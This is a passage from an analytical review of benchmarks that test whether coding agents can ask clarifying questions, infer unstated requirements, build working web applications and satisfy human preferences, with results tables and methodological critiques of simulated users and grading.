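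The list of files complicates the estimates. The original issues don't include it, so an agent in the Interaction condition could learn something that an agent in the Full condition had to find for itself:

| Model | Tasks where the agent obtained file locations | Resolve rate without them | Resolve rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
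| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The agents chose when to ask for locations, so the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty. Still, DeepSeek-V2 did worse without the locations than in the Hidden condition. Most of its gain probably came from learning where to look rather than what the user wanted. Qwen 3 Coder often obtained the locations and then searched the code for them anyway.

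#### Details that a model deleted

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had judged vague. The real issues contained more error messages, code, file references and reproduction steps. GPT-4o had removed the details that people tend to paste in, so the Hidden condition is probably harder than an ordinary vague issue, and asking questions can recover more information.

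They used summaries because an issue that was vague when first written has no verified complete version for the simulated user to answer from. The same problem limits most benchmarks of this kind. *RealSWE* deletes the kinds of information that real users tend to omit, but it has no simulated user.

#### Agents that don't ask

The agents seldom asked questions unless explicitly instructed to. Semantic collapse may be part of the reason, since nothing signals that another interpretation exists when a model interprets a request the same way every time. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues encouraged agents to ask only where necessary, most still couldn't reliably distinguish the summaries from complete issues. Claude Sonnet 4 did so with 89% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84%.

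The main experiment avoided this problem by requiring agents to ask questions. Its results therefore show how well agents use answers, not how they would behave with a user who expected them to say when something was unclear. In the SWE-chat recordings, Claude Code rarely did.

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) also has agents fix repositories by talking to a simulated user, but it gives each user a persona and scores the quality of the dialogue as well as the code. King and Flanigan found that better coding models are not always better at dialogue. Their own agent, designed to follow a more structured conversation, improved on strong baselines by 3% to 14%.

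### SWE-Clar and paying clients

Li and colleagues built SWE-Clar from real commissions rather than shortened issues, choosing 100 software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for which clients had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the messages between each client and freelancer, including some that were only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the tasks. The team replaced the clients' data and online accounts with local substitutes so that the software could run anywhere.

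Each task has four steps:

1. The agent reads an incomplete request, inspects the files and questions a simulated client. It decides when to stop, and it can't start building until then.
2. A supervisor model checks every reply from the client for accuracy, completeness and scope before the agent sees it.
3. The agent builds the software without further help. The implementation score is the share of tasks in which the software passes every acceptance test.
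4. In a separate run from the same conversation, the agent answers about five questions on what the client wants. A judge model gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and the average is the clarification score.

Keeping the last two steps separate matters because an exam question can reveal a requirement. For example, an agent asked to explain which cancellations qualify for a refund would learn that some don't.

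| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score | Requirements that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
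| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Models that explained the requirements better also completed more tasks (r = 0.89). GPT-6 Astra came first on every measure, but it had helped build the tasks, tests and reference solutions. Its four-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is well within the uncertainty for 100 tasks.

Both models that Li and colleagues tested with and without a client did much better when they could ask questions. Most of GLM-5.3 Flash's failures without a client came from missing information, as did most of GPT-5.6 Luna's. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5% of tasks without questions, 39% with them and 71% with the complete requirements. Dividing the first two rates by the third gives an r of about 0.07 without questions and 0.55 with them.

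Agents stopped asking questions early. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the opening request, depending on the model. Agents could recover some of the rest without the client. Without asking any questions, GPT-5.6 Luna still wrote software that passed the tests for 37.5% of individual requirements, but it completed only 6% of tasks.

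Agents still wrongly explained 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, and left out something important about another 2% to 15%. They also sometimes wrote faulty code after a correct explanation. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error while an empty history should give an empty result. But its program converted the data to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list. The client had no further information that would have prevented this failure.

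#### Asking before coding and during it

Li and colleagues also let two models keep questioning the client while writing the software. GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Their clarification scores also fell, by 13 and 22 points.

The researchers suggest that new answers kept changing the agents' earlier decisions until the agents confused old assumptions with current requirements. The experiment covered only the two cheapest models, so stronger ones may cope better. But people who vibe code usually supply requirements bit by bit as they see the results, so the standard version of SWE-Clar, with all the questions at the start, may overstate how well an agent would do in such a conversation.

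Li and colleagues justify the early questions with evidence from the original jobs. When a client revealed requirements after the opening request, on average 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, perhaps sometimes after work had started.

### ICAE-Bench and whole programs

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has agents build whole programs from scratch. Its 480 tasks are based on existing open-source projects in 12 programming languages. For each task, a model writes a complete requirements document from the behaviour of the original program, then a short, vague version of it. The complete documents average 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words) and the vague ones 276.

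A set of prepared records contains everything missing from the vague version. The agent can ask 16 questions. A language model matches each question to the records and returns up to three relevant points, or a standard reply if nothing matches. The model never sees the original code or the hidden tests, so it can't leak them. The agent may choose its own design and programming language, because the tests check only what the program does.

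Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, although GPT-5.5 had recovered more of the hidden requirements (73.7% against 69.6%). Claude Opus 4.8 had helped to check the requirements documents, which may have favoured it slightly. Depending on the model, between 1 and 13 of the 480 finished programs passed every test case.

To separate finding information from using it, Peng and colleagues added all the prepared records to the vague document before the agent started, so it didn't have to ask anything. Four of the six models still did worse than they did with the original complete document. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. Scattered answers are apparently harder to build from than a coherent specification with the same content.

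#### Small changes to the set-up

The team then varied one part of the set-up at a time, using GLM-5.1 on 50 of the smaller projects:

| Set-up | Hidden requirements recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 16 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 8 questions | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 24 questions | 71.4% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as the user | 64.4% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the user | 75.2% | 27.4% |
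| Example tests supplied as files | 61.2% | 61.8% |

Raising the number of questions from 8 to 16 helped a great deal, but raising it to 24 recovered more requirements without improving the program. The extra questions more often matched nothing in the records.

Which model played the user mattered about as much as many differences between coding models. With the same agent, tasks and records, the pass rate ranged from 27.4% to 40.7% depending on the simulated user. The simulated user that revealed the most requirements led to the worst programs. With a different thinking setting for the agent, the range shrank to about 7 percentage points, but the same simulated user still led to the worst results.

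The largest gain came from giving the agent some example tests as files it could run. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it recovered slightly fewer requirements when it had the files. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent being able to check the program immediately. The files also show exactly how to start the program and format its output, so many failures in the standard set-up may concern details that the tests require but a user would hardly notice.

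A similar problem affects some of the hidden requirements, including function names and inputs, rules for unusual cases, and constraints on the program's architecture. ICAE-Bench's simulated user can answer questions about all of these, as a technical product manager might, but a club secretary who can't program could not.

### Asuka-Bench and visible results

People who build software by vibe coding often react to what they see instead of answering questions. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 50 web projects. A coding agent is asked for, say, a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts, and builds a first version. Another agent opens the site in a browser and tests it. A language model turns the failures into feedback, for example that the price doesn't change when the shopper selects a different version of a product. The coding agent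 then gets two chances to improve the site.

The testing agent skips any feature that depends on one that failed, because a user who can't open the cart wouldn't complain that its total is wrong. Skipping these features shortens the feedback and, on average, raised the share of failures that agents fixed by 10.5 percentage points.

In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.4 passed 56.6% of the weighted tests with its first version, 82.1% with its second and 90.1% with its third, when 52% of its projects passed every test. In the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro started slightly behind Qwen3.5-Plus (37.2% against 40.2%) but finished ahead (80.7% against 72.9%), so the ability to use feedback differs from the ability to produce a good first version.

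Only the first version tests what an agent infers without help, and the result is hard to interpret. Some of the requests came from real users, but a language model expanded each one into a detailed specification and then removed the details. One specification has the product list load more items as the shopper scrolls. Numbered pages would also be reasonable, and nobody knows which the person who typed the request would have preferred. Another rule, which most shop owners would want, prevents shoppers from ordering out-of-stock products. A first version loses marks for breaking either rule.

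The later rounds measure repair more than inference, because the feedback comes from the same tests that determine the score. The simulated user also tries unusual inputs, such as ordering more items than are in stock. A real shop owner might never try this, and so would give no feedback about it.

### SWE-CoWork and 26 colleagues

In a company, knowledge of the specification may be spread across several people. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan et al., 2026) places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with different responsibilities and limited knowledge. Each of its 101 assignments comes from a different real repository. After a brief handover, the agent has to work out the requirements from workplace records and colleagues' answers, resolve contradictions and write the code.

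Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German report on the benchmark, that six colleagues hold the requirements for an average assignment and that the reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code. Agents have eight hours. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, although both passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests.

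Xuan and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for each, but neither completed more assignments. The assignments were so large that an agent with all the requirements still got something wrong in nearly every one. In SWE-Clar, where the tasks are smaller, complete requirements raised the share of tasks finished by 26 to 32 percentage points over the version in which the agent could ask questions.

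The team tracked Claude Opus 5.5's work on each requirement. When the model asked about an item of work, its first question went to the right person 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it followed up poorly. According to Cornelißen, colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never returned to the question. Of the requirements it reported as complete, 31% failed their tests.

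Cornelißen reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro sent almost no messages to colleagues and learned roughly 2% of what they knew. Access to colleagues who have the answers is evidently not enough to make an agent ask.

### Simulated users and real ones

All these benchmarks give the simulated user or colleagues a finished specification. Real users often have to work out what they want and change their requirements along the way, as in CropChat's sessions. Some, like the owner of the online shop with the failing checkout, are mistaken about how to reach their goal. Others know exactly what they want but struggle to describe it, as some of the Zurich students did.

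Simulated users also answer questions about details that a real user wouldn't care about. If the club needs the longest name only to set a column's width, a real secretary asked about ties would say "whichever is easier". A simulated secretary with a complete specification would name a rule, and the tests would enforce it. Asking questions therefore yields more information in these benchmarks than it would with many real users, and agents get less practice at recognising choices they could make themselves.

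Simulated users also differ from people in patience. SWE-Clar sets no limit on the number of questions, and ICAE-Bench allows 16 about a single program. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a small simulated organisation, acknowledges that its simulated coworkers may be more cooperative or more patient than people. A benchmark could deduct points for each question, but the right deduction depends on the user. A client who has paid $4,000 will probably answer more questions than someone making a weekend project.

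#### Wrong answers from the simulated user

A simulated user can also give wrong answers about the specification it holds. SWE-Clar's supervisor reviewed 4,418 questions and asked for at least one revision in 561 cases. The simulated user's first reply had been wrong in 53.5% of those cases, or about 300. That is nearly 7% of all replies, and any errors the supervisor missed would raise that share. After revision, about 58 of the 561 replies were wrong, including about 16 that had been correct before the supervisor intervened.

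An agent that follows one of these wrong answers fails through no fault of its own, as does an agent that asks a sensible question in words that match none of ICAE-Bench's records. Having a supervisor review the answers is a good remedy for the first problem, and would benefit the benchmarks that rely on a single unchecked model.

#### Comparisons with people

Comparisons with recorded users in SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf showed that a simulated user can sound natural but react differently from a real one.

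Li, Wu and Chang had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 of ClarEval's requests and of real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The averages were 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5, which is not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the requests are worded naturally, but it isn't evidence that the scripted replies are realistic. People also write differently on a public forum, where strangers need the background, than to a coding agent that can already see the project.

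The people who answered ClarifyGPT's questions worked from the benchmark's tests, so they had as complete a specification as a simulated user. A more informative experiment would have the original clients of SWE-Clar's jobs answer the agents' questions, then compare the resulting software with what the same agents built for the simulated clients. If the agents ranked in the same order with real and simulated clients, the simulated clients would be good enough for comparing models, even if they were unrealistically patient.

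#### How designers respond

Vijayvargiya and colleagues state that the simulated user in Ambig-SWE is meant to supply missing information in a controlled way, not to imitate real users. That is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a test of whether agents can use answers. ClarEval's fixed scripts and ICAE-Bench's prepared records also give up some realism for control.

Other benchmarks make the simulated user less predictable. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives simulated users different personas and has some of them change their requirements. In a preliminary test on 11 tasks, agents broke existing code more often when the requirements changed or set few constraints. *SWE-Touch* has users edit the code while the agent is working, so the agent must notice the edits and reconcile them with its own. Current models largely can't do this, and a simulated user who only sends messages would not expose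 the problem.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) doubts that any single simulated user could be realistic. The study covers 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with agents in JetBrains code editors. Only 33% had three or more messages from the user. These longer sessions differed markedly from samples from three public collections in their length and in the kinds and order of users' requests. Titov therefore recommends that designers choose a particular group of users and match the simulation to that group's measured behavior.

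Titov also split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into several steps. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents and had no consistent effect on the resolve rate. The task descriptions were already complete, so the agent received the same requirements over more messages and had nothing new to find out.

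## Benchmarks that grade whole applications or human preference

A simulated user changes what an agent can find out before it writes code. Other benchmarks change the grading by having a person or an AI agent try out the finished product as a user would. The coding agent can then choose its own files, function names and database, and a working program doesn't fail because a helper function isn't called `get_annotation`.

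This also changes how designers can word the tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend web applications, compares one of its requests with a task from the older Web-Bench. The Web-Bench task is to create a `BlogList` component, put each title in an element with the class `list-item`, and place the list, 300 pixels wide, on the left of `Main.tsx`. These fixed names help a test script find the list. The EvoWeb request, for a site that gathers a person's links on one page, begins "I keep wanting my best stuff on top" and doesn't name any files or components.

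### ViBench

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of grading for 15 web applications. The team came from Replit, Carnegie Mellon University and Georgian, an investment firm. In *Vibe Check*, Vaezipoor describes how they wrote the tasks. They began with anonymised versions of applications that Replit users had built, such as a booking system for a barber's shop. For each one, they wrote a plain-English requirements document that describes what the application should do and leaves the technical choices to the agent. They then wrote test plans that describe how someone would use the finished application, for example to make a booking or play a round of the party game Mafia.

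An AI agent carries out each plan in a browser, which it controls with short pieces of code. It adapts to what it finds, so it doesn't need to know in advance how the application works inside. Human experts agreed with its verdicts on 99% of 1,082 test steps.

Nine models built applications from scratch and added features to existing ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first attempt 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 42% of the time. The unrounded scores match 48 and 44 successes in 105 builds, a difference of four builds. No model with downloadable weights exceeded 12%, although some of them did well on SWE-bench.

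Adding a feature was easier than building from scratch when the agent started from a sound reference version. But seven of the nine models did worse when they had to extend their own earlier code. Vibe coding usually involves extending the agent's own code, since the next request builds on its first version.

These scores soon went out of date. By May 2026, according to Vaezipoor, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the benchmark's tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. The later figures cover only building from scratch, across 24 applications, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the earlier scores.

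### ViBench 2.0

A harder version, *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), followed in November 2026. It has agents build 17 web products modelled on widely used software, through a total of 241 successive feature requests, or about 14 per product. The grader judges each product only when it is finished, using an average of 32 test plans per product (544 in total). A build passes only if every plan passes.

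The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model delivered one. A gap like this is what you'd expect when one failure is enough to sink a build. If a product had 32 plans and each passed independently with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them passed would be

$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

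If the 98% and the 65% belong to the same model, its failures are concentrated in some of the builds.

Such a strict score also magnifies grading mistakes. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of plans would reject about 28% of perfect products with 32 plans each. One wrong verdict does less harm in *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), another benchmark of web applications, because Vals AI, the company behind it, passes a workflow if more than 90% of its steps succeed. Catasta reports validating ViBench's grading protocol to keep the score reliable, which matters because browser agents can be inconsistent. In *Vibe Code Bench*, agreement between pairs of evaluators ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%, so ViBench's 99% agreement for its own evaluator doesn't generalize to all browser grading.

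Catasta also reports that pass@1 rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family, while the cost per build fell by more than half. These figures come from the eight products that Replit has published. Replit has held back the other nine, which should limit contamination.

Michele Catasta is Replit's president and head of AI, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026). Replit uses the benchmark to select the models for its platform, so it has a good reason to want an accurate ranking. But it also sells vibe coding and benefits from evidence that agents are getting better at building finished products. Georgian, which led a $400 million investment in Replit in March 2026, has a similar interest in the original ViBench. Outsiders can at least rerun the tests on the eight public products.

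### Whether the test plans require inference

A browser grader can pass applications that behave correctly even if their code differs. Whether the benchmark also tests specification inference depends on how much of the intended behaviour the request states.

In the EvoWeb request, for example, the user wants a button that pins a link to the top of its group and buttons that move a link up or down. The request also covers details that a hurried user might omit. The preview must show the same order as the page where the user manages the links, an unpinned link must return to its old position, and moving up a link that is already at the top "shouldn't do anything weird".

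Here are some checks that a tester could write for it. They are invented, and not EvoWeb's own:

| Check | What the request specifies |
|---|---|
| Pin the third link in a group and look at the preview | The link is at the top |
| Unpin the link | It returns to third place |
| Press "Move Up" on the first link | Nothing "weird" happens |
| Pin two links | Nothing about which comes first |
| Pin the third link, delete the first, then unpin | Nothing about the new position |

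An agent can pass the first two checks by following the request. The third takes a little judgement, though most programmers would have the button do nothing. The last two have no stated answer. If the tester accepts any sensible order for two pinned links, the check doesn't test inference. If the tester requires the most recently pinned link to come first, the agent has to guess, and the check could be as unfair as an overly strict test in SWE-bench.

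ViBench's test plans seem to be mostly of the first type. The same team wrote the requirements documents, which describe what each application should do, and the plans, which check that the application does it. If the document for the barber's shop includes a rule against double bookings, a plan that tries to book the same slot twice tests coding. If the document left the rule out, the same plan would test inference, and most barbers would consider it fair. The team's documents also replace whatever the original Replit users typed.

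ViBench 2.0 leaves more room for inference because a later request can affect a feature from an earlier one in ways that neither request mentions. A user who asks for pinned links in one message and a search box in another may never say whether pinned links should come first in the search results. The agent then has to decide, although the test plans may not check its choice.

Familiar products make this easier. EvoWeb based its request on features of Linktree and Carrd, two services for building simple web pages, and ViBench 2.0 models its products on well-known software. A model asked for something like Slack, the workplace chat program, has probably been trained on text describing how Slack handles a deleted message. Such training wouldn't help with the running club, because only the secretary knows the rules for the joke prize.

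On this evidence, ViBench and its successor mainly measure c, the chance of coding a known requirement correctly, though they give the agent far more freedom in how to do it. Replit could use its records of users' conversations to find out how much they also measure r. It could give agents a user's own opening message instead of the requirements document, and keep only the test plans that the message can fairly support. The pass rate with the message divided by the pass rate with the document would estimate r for people who mostly don't write code, who are missing from SWE-chat.

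### VibeSWEBench

*VibeSWEBench*, by Islam, Ali and colleagues, is also meant to test agents on realistic work, but it grades them with conventional test suites that people have validated. Its 109 tasks come from two backend projects (a backend is the part of a program that stores and processes data out of the user's sight). They cover building new software, extending it, repairing bugs and working with databases. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, earned 20.87% of the available points. It scored 36.11% on bug repair but 2.56% on new software, and no agent completed any of the hardest tasks.

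Some of the tasks come from sessions in which a human developer corrected an agent that had failed. Trajectory unrolling splits these sessions into separate single-turn tasks and keeps the developer's corrections. The benchmark doesn't need a language model to play the developer, so it avoids the unrealistic reactions that Kim and colleagues found in simulated users.

But a recorded correction reveals what the user wanted. Suppose an agent listed the running club's former members along with the current ones, and the developer told it to leave the former members out. A task built from that session would include the correction, so an agent that would have left them out anyway gets no credit for its better judgement. The task tests whether an agent can use feedback, which is an important part of vibe coding but comes after the agent has tried to work out what the user wants.

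Islam and colleagues also describe their bug repairs as "specification-driven", which suggests that the agent is given a description of correct behaviour. The tasks to build new software could still involve inference, but the 2.56% score doesn't show whether they do. A backend has no buttons for a browser agent to find, so tests must usually send data to particular addresses in a particular format. If the instructions include those details, the low score mostly reflects the difficulty of the coding, but if they don't, some failures may come from names that nobody could guess. VibeSWEBench therefore allows less variety in the code than ViBench does, and its design doesn't clearly indicate that it measures inference better.

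### SWE-IF and explicit wishes

Two programs can behave identically and still differ in ways a user cares about. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), originally titled Vibe Checker, gives the example of a user who asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a `for` loop. A recursive function returns the same numbers and passes the same tests, but it isn't what the user asked for.

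The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, began with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a program that checks the style of Python code. They reduced these to a core set and added a few about documentation, which gave 30 instructions. One sets a maximum line length, such as 79 characters. Another limits the number of branches in a function, or places where the code can take different paths. Each instruction has an automatic checker that returns pass or fail.

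They then added five instructions to each of 2,195 tasks from the existing benchmarks BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. A language model went through the 30 instructions in random order and picked ones that were relevant to the task and didn't conflict. In one setting, the model under test received all five with the task. In the other, it wrote the code first and revised it as the instructions arrived one by one.

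The original unit tests measure whether the code still works. If $S_0$ is the score without added instructions and $S_k$ the score with k of them, the functional regression is

$$FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

A second score covers the instructions. If $I_j$ is 1 when the code follows instruction j and 0 when it doesn't, the share followed is

$$\text{IF}_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_j$$

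A stricter version, like TiGanEval's success score, gives 1 only if the code follows all k instructions.

The 31 models date from 2025 or earlier. On BigCodeBench's tasks, Claude 4 Opus did best when it received everything at once, following all five instructions in 46.75% of cases. It followed 85.6% of the individual instructions, so its mistakes were almost independent of one another (0.856⁵ ≈ 0.46). These rates are lower than they would be for ordinary instructions because the researchers had dropped most of the easy ones.

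Extra instructions also broke working code. Adding five instructions lowered the average score on BigCodeBench's unit tests by about 6% when models received them all at once and by about 9% when they received them one at a time. However, models followed more of the instructions when given them one at a time. People who vibe code usually make requests this way, so they may get more of what they ask for but lose features that used to work.

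All of these instructions appear in the prompt, so SWE-IF measures whether a model follows stated instructions, and a model that never infers anything could get a perfect score. This is still worth measuring, since violated constraints were the most common form of misalignment that Tang and colleagues found in real sessions. To test inference with the same checkers, a researcher could place the task in a project where every file keeps its lines to 79 characters, leave that rule out of the prompt, and see whether the agent follows the pattern. Even then, most of the 30 rules concern the text of the code, which many vibe coders never read.

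#### The link with human preference

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether their scores match what people like. They used ratings from LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. The researchers combined the two scores as

$$\alpha\,\text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Func}$$

where Func is pass@1 on the original tasks, IF is the score with one added instruction, and α is the weight on following instructions. They then tried different values of α and compared the combined score with the ratings.

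A mixture of the two scores matched the ratings better than either score alone. On BigCodeBench's tasks, the best weight was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. Instruction following alone matched the ratings better than correctness alone on these tasks, by more than 0.1 in Spearman correlation, but correctness alone was the better match on LiveCodeBench's contest problems.

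The mixture can match LMArena ratings better than task success alone, as it does for GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 solved fewer of the BigCodeBench tasks (46.5% against 49.8%), but it followed more instructions (82.9% against 77.5%) and had a much higher LMArena rating (1467 against 1352). With α at 0.4, GPT-5 scores slightly higher, 61.1 to 60.9. For other pairs, the mixture doesn't match the ratings. On the same tasks, o4-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures, but o4-mini's rating was 42 points lower.

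The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers chose the weight using the same ratings they were trying to match, and the best mixture can never do worse than either score alone. The correlation also compares whole models, and a generally better model will tend to follow more instructions and win more votes, even if the voters never gave it an instruction about line length. The study supports measuring both scores, but it doesn't establish that following instructions won the votes.

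### Human preference as a standard

Asking people which program they prefer requires no written specification. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page describes a leaderboard, formerly WebDev Arena, where a user requests a web application and votes between the results of two anonymous models. Suppose the club secretary asks for a page that announces the winner of the longest-name prize. If one version names a single winner and the other has tied members share the prize, the secretary can pick the second without having thought to mention ties.

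A statistical method turns many such votes into ratings. On the scale that LMArena uses, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. GPT-5's lead of 115 points over GPT-4o means that it should win about 66% of votes between them.

Votes can reward a good guess about an unstated wish, which neither ViBench's plans nor SWE-IF's checkers do reliably. But a vote doesn't show the reason for the choice. The secretary might reject a page because the model misunderstood the prize, because a button doesn't work, or because the colours are ugly. A vote also shows only which page is better, not whether either one is useful.

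An average over many users can also hide differences between them. Suppose 60% of people who ask for such a page want a shared prize and 40% want a single winner. If the pages are otherwise equal, a model whose pages always split the prize wins 60% of votes against one whose pages always name a single winner, which gives it a lead of about 70 rating points. The higher-rated model has learned the popular choice, which is a sensible default, but it may be no better at noticing when a particular user wants something else.

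#### Who votes

An important strength of arenas is that the person who votes also wrote the request. But many voters are probably trying out the models and will never use the result, so they won't discover through use that, for example, a barbershop's booking system can't handle two barbers.

Raters hired to compare programs have only the request to judge them by. They don't know that the club has always given the prize to whoever joined first, so they have to guess the specification, just as the model did. If a rater makes the same wrong guess as the model, the program gets a good rating even though it gives the secretary the wrong winner. High agreement between raters wouldn't expose this problem, because they could all interpret the request in the same conventional way.

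Presentation also sways votes. LMArena publishes ratings with an adjustment meant to separate style from substance, which can change the order of the leading models. In the September 2025 ratings that Zhong and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 4 Opus by 38 points before the adjustment and trailed by 11 points after it.

#### Faults that voters can't see

A voter who tries a program for a few minutes can't be expected to find security holes, and SWE-chat's users didn't complain more when the code had more of them. A browser test that only checks whether a member can log in can also miss them.

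*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes SusVibes, a benchmark that tests for these faults directly. Its tasks come from features that a human developer first wrote insecurely and later had to fix. Each request describes what the feature should do but leaves out the security risk, since vibe coders are usually unaware of it. Hidden tests check both that the feature works and that an attacker can't exploit it. The security tests are wide tests, but hardly any user would want the insecure version. SusVibes therefore tests the inference of an implicit requirement more directly than ViBench or SWE-IF, though only for security.

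According to *Partial Routing* (2026), Replit vets changes to its agent with both ViBench and online A/B tests, in which it gives different users different versions of the agent and compares the results. These users have their own projects and know what they meant, so they can react to a misreading that no test plan anticipated, though not to a security flaw they haven't noticed.
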